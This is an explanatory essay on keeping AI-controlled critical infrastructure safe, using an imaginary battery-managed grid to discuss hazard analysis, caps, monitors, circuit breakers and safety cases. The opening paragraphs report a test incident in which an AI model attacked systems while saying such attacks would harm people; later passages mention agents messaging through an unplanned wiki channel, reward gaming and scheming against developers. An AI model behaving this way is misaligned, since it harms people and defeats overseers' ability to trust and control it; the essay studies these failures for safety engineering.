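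When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the incident for that second inquiry, they also questioned the model. Claude Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Interviewing the model alone would therefore have misled an investigator about what it would do. The original log could not have shown this either. The researchers needed the same model, a copy of the test environment and many repetitions, which few operators of a commercial system could arrange. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Reid and colleagues note that it does not always match what a model goes on to do, and that training for performance can make it harder to read.

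Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, gives a separate analysis that outsiders can compare with AISI's. It attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which had made 43 attempts at the challenge. But neither organisation was as independent as an air accident agency, since AISI had designed the test and deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic had built the model. If the agent had belonged to a third company and caused harm together with another firm's agent, an investigator would probably have needed a court order to see both agents' logs.

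## How can a critical system be kept safe when it cannot be fully predicted?

Failures are harder to prevent when nobody can predict everything a system will do, but designers can still limit what it is able to do. They decide which outcomes would be harmful, then look for conditions that rule those outcomes out, whatever else happens.

In the imaginary grid, an engineer can limit the size of a deviation without predicting how each battery will behave. When 120 batteries each correct 2 per cent of the same reading, a deviation of 0.1 grows at every step. Suppose the engineer caps each battery's correction at 0.001 per step, so that together they can shift the frequency by at most 0.12. The grid is still unstable, but the deviation stops growing after a few steps and swings steadily between about 0.055 and −0.065. Even if each battery ran a learned program that nobody understood, the batteries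 could not push the frequency more than 0.12 past its target, as long as they always pushed towards it.

The cap also slows correction, so a deviation of 0.6 would now take at least five steps to remove. Its protection depends on which way the batteries push and how many there are. Batteries that pushed the wrong way could add 0.12 at every step, and twice as many batteries would double the ceiling. Designers therefore need a systematic way to find the conditions a safeguard depends on.

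### STPA on a grid with AI-controlled batteries

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard-analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as inadequate control. Analysts start from the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes four steps, which might go as follows in a scenario where one company's AI agent manages the 120 batteries.

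Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome people are unwilling to accept, such as a death, a blackout or ruined equipment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a frequency outside its permitted range or an overloaded power line. The list stays short because it leaves out causes.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which information comes back. The grid operator sets limits for the company, the agent sets each battery's correction and charging times, and the batteries exchange power with the grid. The batteries receive frequency readings, and the agent receives their charge levels. The drawing already shows a gap, because nobody receives a count of the batteries other companies have connected.

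The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. STPA lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and each example found leads to a safety constraint.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the grid | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| the controller does not give it | the batteries do not respond when a power station trips | enough batteries must hold charge in reserve |
| the controller gives it when it does harm | 120 batteries each correct 2 per cent of the same reading | the combined correction must stay below twice the deviation |
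| it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | a battery acts on a reading from before the others' last correction | every correction must use a fresh reading |
| it lasts too long or ends too soon | the agent goes on charging at a low price after a line has become overloaded | charging must stop within seconds of an overload signal |

Finally, the analysts ask why a controller would give such a command. This could happen even if no part is broken. The agent might allow too strong a correction because it counts only its own company's batteries. Or, if the grid operator pays for every unit of correction, a learning agent could discover that it earns more when the frequency swings, though nobody intended that. Possible remedies include a shared register of batteries or payment for a steady frequency.

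The method creates a lot of work for analysts. Five controllers with ten commands each give 200 possible unsafe actions, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework* notes that analysts consider each action under four types of scenario, which makes 800 cases. The paper proposes using a language model to help. The results also depend on where analysts draw the system's boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that system failures often come from a boundary drawn too narrowly, and that AI that uses ordinary language can become part of people's work well beyond the boundary its designers had in mind.

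### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each part of a system or step of a process could fail. In radiotherapy, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, the team scores each failure for how likely it is, how easily staff would detect it, and how severe it would be if undetected. On the grid, a team would list a dead battery or a faulty meter but could easily leave out 120 working batteries, because none of them has failed.

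*An LLM-Integrated Framework* cites Leveson and John Thomas for the claim that STPA finds more causes than older methods and takes less time. Both helped develop STPA, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have applied STPA and an older method to the same AI system and counted the causes each one found.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence in STPA's favour. The paper analyses a prototype with two robotic arms that support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when staff cannot hold them because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than failed components. But the researchers paired STPA with SHARD, a method for examining what happens if information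 or an action is missing, unneeded, early, late or wrong. Their results therefore don't show what FMEA would have missed.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three kinds of machine learning, from a simple statistical model to a generative one, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who used STPA on a system that monitors prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

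FMEA is changing too. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports on a version for machine learning, and Pan and colleagues propose one that includes failures of whole networks of agents. A team that lists "all the agents make the same mistake" as a failure mode has found that danger without STPA. Radiotherapy might be a good field for comparing FMEA and STPA directly, since *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of both there.

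The choice of method may matter less than whether anyone uses one. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance. Finding a hazard also does not remove it. Leveson recounts that company audits had identified serious risks before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, but the audits did not lead to action.

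### Weaker, staggered and limited corrections

One way to keep the batteries' combined correction below twice the deviation is to split them into three groups of 40 that take turns, each taking a fresh reading first. Every turn then multiplies the deviation by 1 − 40 × 0.02 = 0.2, so a deviation of 0.1 falls to 0.02, then 0.004, then 0.0008.

If two groups act together by accident, the factor is −0.6 and the deviation still shrinks. But if all three groups use the reading from the start of the round, the factor for the round is −1.4 again, as if they had not taken turns. The shared clock that keeps the groups apart is also a new common cause of failure, so a battery that loses the clock signal should stop correcting, or correct very little.

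Engineers can also make each correction weaker. If they expect up to 1,000 batteries, they might set k, the fraction of a deviation that each battery corrects, to 0.001. With only 120 batteries on the grid, a deviation shrinks by 12 per cent per step and takes about 18 steps to fall by 90 per cent, which may be too slow when a power station trips. The operator could avoid this delay by broadcasting the number of batteries, N, and telling each one to set k to 1/N. But if the operator broadcasts 50 when the true number is 120, each battery will set k to 0.02 and the original failure will return.

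Or the operator can limit scale directly by refusing the hundredth battery. AI developers have begun to set similar limits. The Singapore Consensus describes caps on how many agents may run at once, how far they may delegate work to other agents, and how much damage one failure can do. Such a cap works for one company's agents, but if ten companies each keep to a limit that is safe for only one, the total may be ten times too high.

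### Isolation and diversity

Isolating parts of a system stops a failure from spreading, but doesn't necessarily prevent one. Suppose the operator splits the imaginary grid into four separate islands with 30 batteries each. All four islands are unstable, even though 30 is far below the whole grid's limit of 100. Each island has only a quarter of the heavy rotating machinery that resists changes in frequency, so the same power from a battery now moves the frequency four times as far. This raises k to 0.08, and 30 × 0.08 is 2.4, so the factor is still −1.4. A collapse in one island would no longer bring down the others, but each island can no longer draw power from the others either.

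Software agents need to be isolated from every channel they could use, including ones nobody has thought of. OpenAI's agents, for example, exchanged messages on a German wiki. Infrastructure has a similar problem with hidden dependencies. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid but also depends on power, water and telecommunications. A plan to restart a grid after a blackout should therefore not require an AI service whose data centre lost power in the same blackout.

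Diversity does not help against some systemic failures. If the 120 batteries came from ten makers and had ten different values of k, the factor would be 1 minus the sum of k over all 120 batteries, which is still −1.4 if the average k is 0.02. Different response times would help more, because they would spread the corrections out.

Diversity is more useful against shared misjudgement, such as many trading agents misreading the same forecast, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The National Academies suggest adding radar and laser sensors, which can work well when recognition from camera images fails. Instruments that rely on different physics are probably safer than two models trained on much the same data. Each addition also needs its own tests, and somebody has to decide what the system does when the sources disagree.

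### Monitors and circuit breakers

A runtime monitor, or guard, checks a system while it is in use and switches it to a safer state when it nears a limit. The National Academies explain why machine learning needs guards. The best image-recognition score they cite is 97.0 per cent, but safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion. If every recognition error were dangerous, a guard would have to catch all but about one in 30 million of them. Most errors are harmless, so the true requirement is looser, but if the guard were a second AI model, testing still could not come close to confirming that it was reliable enough. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want layers of guards, in which the first may use AI but the last should be a simple device that engineers can understand completely.

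On the imaginary grid, each battery could have a monitor that works without the value of N, halving k whenever a reading is on the opposite side of the target from the previous one and further away. With 120 batteries, the deviation goes from 0.1 to −0.14. Every battery then halves its correction, the factor becomes −0.2, and the next deviation is only 0.028. With 500 batteries, the rule also works eventually, but the deviation first goes through −0.9, 3.6 and −5.4, by which point a real grid would have blacked out.

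The rule can also react when nothing is wrong. With 50 batteries and only random disturbances, a quarter of all readings would meet its condition by chance, and the batteries would soon reduce their corrections to almost nothing through repeated halving. To prevent this, the monitor has to ignore small deviations and let k recover slowly, but the more it ignores, the later it acts. The National Academies describe the same trade-off for tools that detect when a system has left the conditions it was designed for.

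This monitor needs only a frequency meter. The guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other road users, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept is difficult without machine learning. They propose reducing the trust placed in such guards by using several different ones and defining the conditions for each very narrowly.

Market circuit breakers apply the same idea to prices. The five-second pause in E-mini trading on 6 May 2010 broke the loop in which programs reacted to one another, and gave buyers time to return. Since 2013, US exchanges have halted all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, which happened on four days in March 2020. China's circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. Traders rushed to sell before the next halt, the market closed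 early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the rule. A halt can also drive sellers to a related market that is still open.

In software, a circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service after several failures and lets it try again later. This cuts off the retries that sustain a metastable failure. But if all the callers try again at once, they can overload the service a second time, so programmers add random delays. Pan and colleagues list circuit breakers among the controls for failures that spread through a network of AI agents, where synchronised restarts would be just as risky.

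### Can a system give warning before it becomes unstable?

A system close to instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, so their effects pile up. Suppose a random disturbance with variance s² hits the grid at each step, independently of the ones before. Then

next deviation = a × deviation + disturbance,

where a is the factor 1 − Nk. Once the variance V of the deviation has settled, it must satisfy V = a²V + s², which gives

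V = s² / (1 − a²).

| Batteries | Factor a | Variance, if s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 75 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| 95 | −0.9 | 5.3 |
| 99 | −0.98 | 25 |

An operator who saw the variance climb from 1 to 5 could stop connecting batteries without knowing N or k. However, high variance can also come from having too few batteries. In the first row, one battery gives the same variance as 99 because its corrections are too weak to keep the frequency near its target. The operator can tell the two cases apart by the correlation between successive readings, which equals a. Successive readings tend to stay on the same side of the target with one battery, but alternate sides with 99.

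The signal becomes harder to measure as the danger grows. Successive readings depend on each other more strongly at 99 batteries than at 50, so an operator needs about 50 times as many to estimate the variance equally well.

In several situations, variance gives no useful warning. If a software update activates 30 more batteries overnight, the grid goes from 90 to 120 without passing through the values in between. The four power lines that shared a load can survive the loss of one line at 74 per cent of capacity but not at 76 per cent, yet their loads fluctuate in the same way at both levels. Variance also reflects the response to small disturbances, so it may not reveal how large a surge a server can absorb before retries take over. Calm weather can hide the trend too. If the disturbances are half their usual size, 90 batteries produce a variance of only 0.7, less than 50 batteries produce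 on a normal day.

Even a clear warning may lead operators to the wrong remedy. Before the Iberian blackout, operators saw oscillations in the grid and damped them, but their measures raised the voltage, and excessive voltage caused the blackout.

### When safeguards cause trouble

Perrow's objection that safeguards mostly make systems more complex applies to some measures more than others. Reducing k adds no parts to the grid, but taking turns requires a clock, and a monitor is another program with its own thresholds. This is a reason to loosen the coupling first and add guards only for the danger that remains. Analysts can also include each guard as a controller in the STPA drawing and ask what happens if it acts at the wrong time. A monitor that disconnected all 120 batteries at once would remove their support in the middle of a disturbance, much as the Spanish generators' self-protection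 made matters worse.

People are often the last safeguard, but they may be too slow. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for AI in infrastructure: the AI acts alone within fixed limits, acts under a supervisor who can override it, waits for approval of each important action, or works within goals and limits that people set at the strategic level. They would let machines balance a smart grid alone, because that takes milliseconds, but require human approval to restore service after an outage. The Iberian grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation. In failures that fast, people can exercise control only by setting the limits in advance.

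Operators who rarely act also lose practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend simulator training and exercises, and warn that a constant stream of AI alerts can overwhelm operators. Keeping operators in practice may become harder, since Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave people fewer opportunities to step in.

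Flight 447 also illustrates the problem of systems that have no safe state. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop as a train can, and a surgical robot that freezes mid-operation endangers the patient. Designers of such systems need a reduced service to fall back on. The mammography robot has several levels of stop. If the patient says "stop", the arms stop moving but the system keeps monitoring. A separate emergency stop disables the motors, which might be risky for someone the arms are holding up. At the end of a session, the arms become soft and yielding for the few seconds until staff take over.

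A partial response can also be safer than a full stop. In an example from the National Academies, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead slows down and moves closer to give its cameras a better view. If there is no fallback or cautious action, it may be better not to give the task to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby say that failing and then recovering is not a suitable strategy for systems whose failure would be irreversible.

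### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the National Academies, UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. For the imaginary grid, the main claim might be that the frequency will stay within its permitted range. Narrower claims would support it, such as that there are never more than 99 batteries, that each uses a fresh reading, and that the monitor acts in time. The evidence would come from the register of batteries, tests of the clocks and simulations of the monitor.

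The argument shows what would invalidate it. The hundredth battery undermines the first claim, so the case should lapse until someone revises it. A new AI model also undermines any claim that rests on tests of the old one, so an operator whose supplier releases a model every few months would have to revise the case several times a year.

A safety case can leave out a hazard that nobody has found. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that high confidence is impossible without a systematic search for hazards. It cites Greenblatt, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases of that quality, partly because they would have to rule out models that scheme against their developers. The people who write a safety case usually also want permission to operate, and having somebody else check the case partly addresses this problem. The National Academies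 recommend that a separate team set its own data requirements for testing. Systemic failures are harder to cover because no single company has the information to argue that a whole market or grid is safe.

### Who would have to act?

Three recent sets of recommendations divide the work of keeping such systems safe differently. The National Academies (2025) ask mainly for research and a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with safety engineering. They want components that can estimate their uncertainty in each case and detect inputs they can't handle reliably. Much of this work would fall to researchers, universities and their funders. The National Academies also call for an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses, and for enforced upgrades to systems already in use, which would require regulators. They concentrate on physical systems such as vehicles and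 power grids, and their evidence ends in 2024, before agents from different companies had begun to work together on any scale.

The Singapore Consensus of 2026 asks developers of such agents to set rules for delegation and to study how errors could spread. Organisations that deploy agents should test them together, even if each has passed alone. Shutdown controls should be out of the agent's reach and allow milder responses, such as slowing it down. Controls on the whole system are a shared responsibility. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, but it is not binding, and it acknowledges that methods for systems of many agents are still being researched. It also finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so part of the problem is that companies have too little incentive to use them.

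Pendleton and colleagues address the US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, drawing on established practice for bringing new technology into critical systems. Their main concern is timing. Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues argue that changing course will be difficult and extremely expensive once AI is equally embedded in infrastructure.

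Operators can use the simpler measures now rather than wait years for research when time is reportedly short. Engineers already understand caps, staggered timing and basic monitors well, so the obstacle is more often a lack of authority. A battery maker can limit what its own product does, but it cannot count its competitors' batteries. The grid operator could count them all if their owners had to register them, and could refuse the hundredth if its connection rules allowed that. Only a legislature or regulator can usually impose such duties on every owner. Without them, "shared responsibility" for the whole grid may mean that each company keeps to its own limit and nobody adds up the total.
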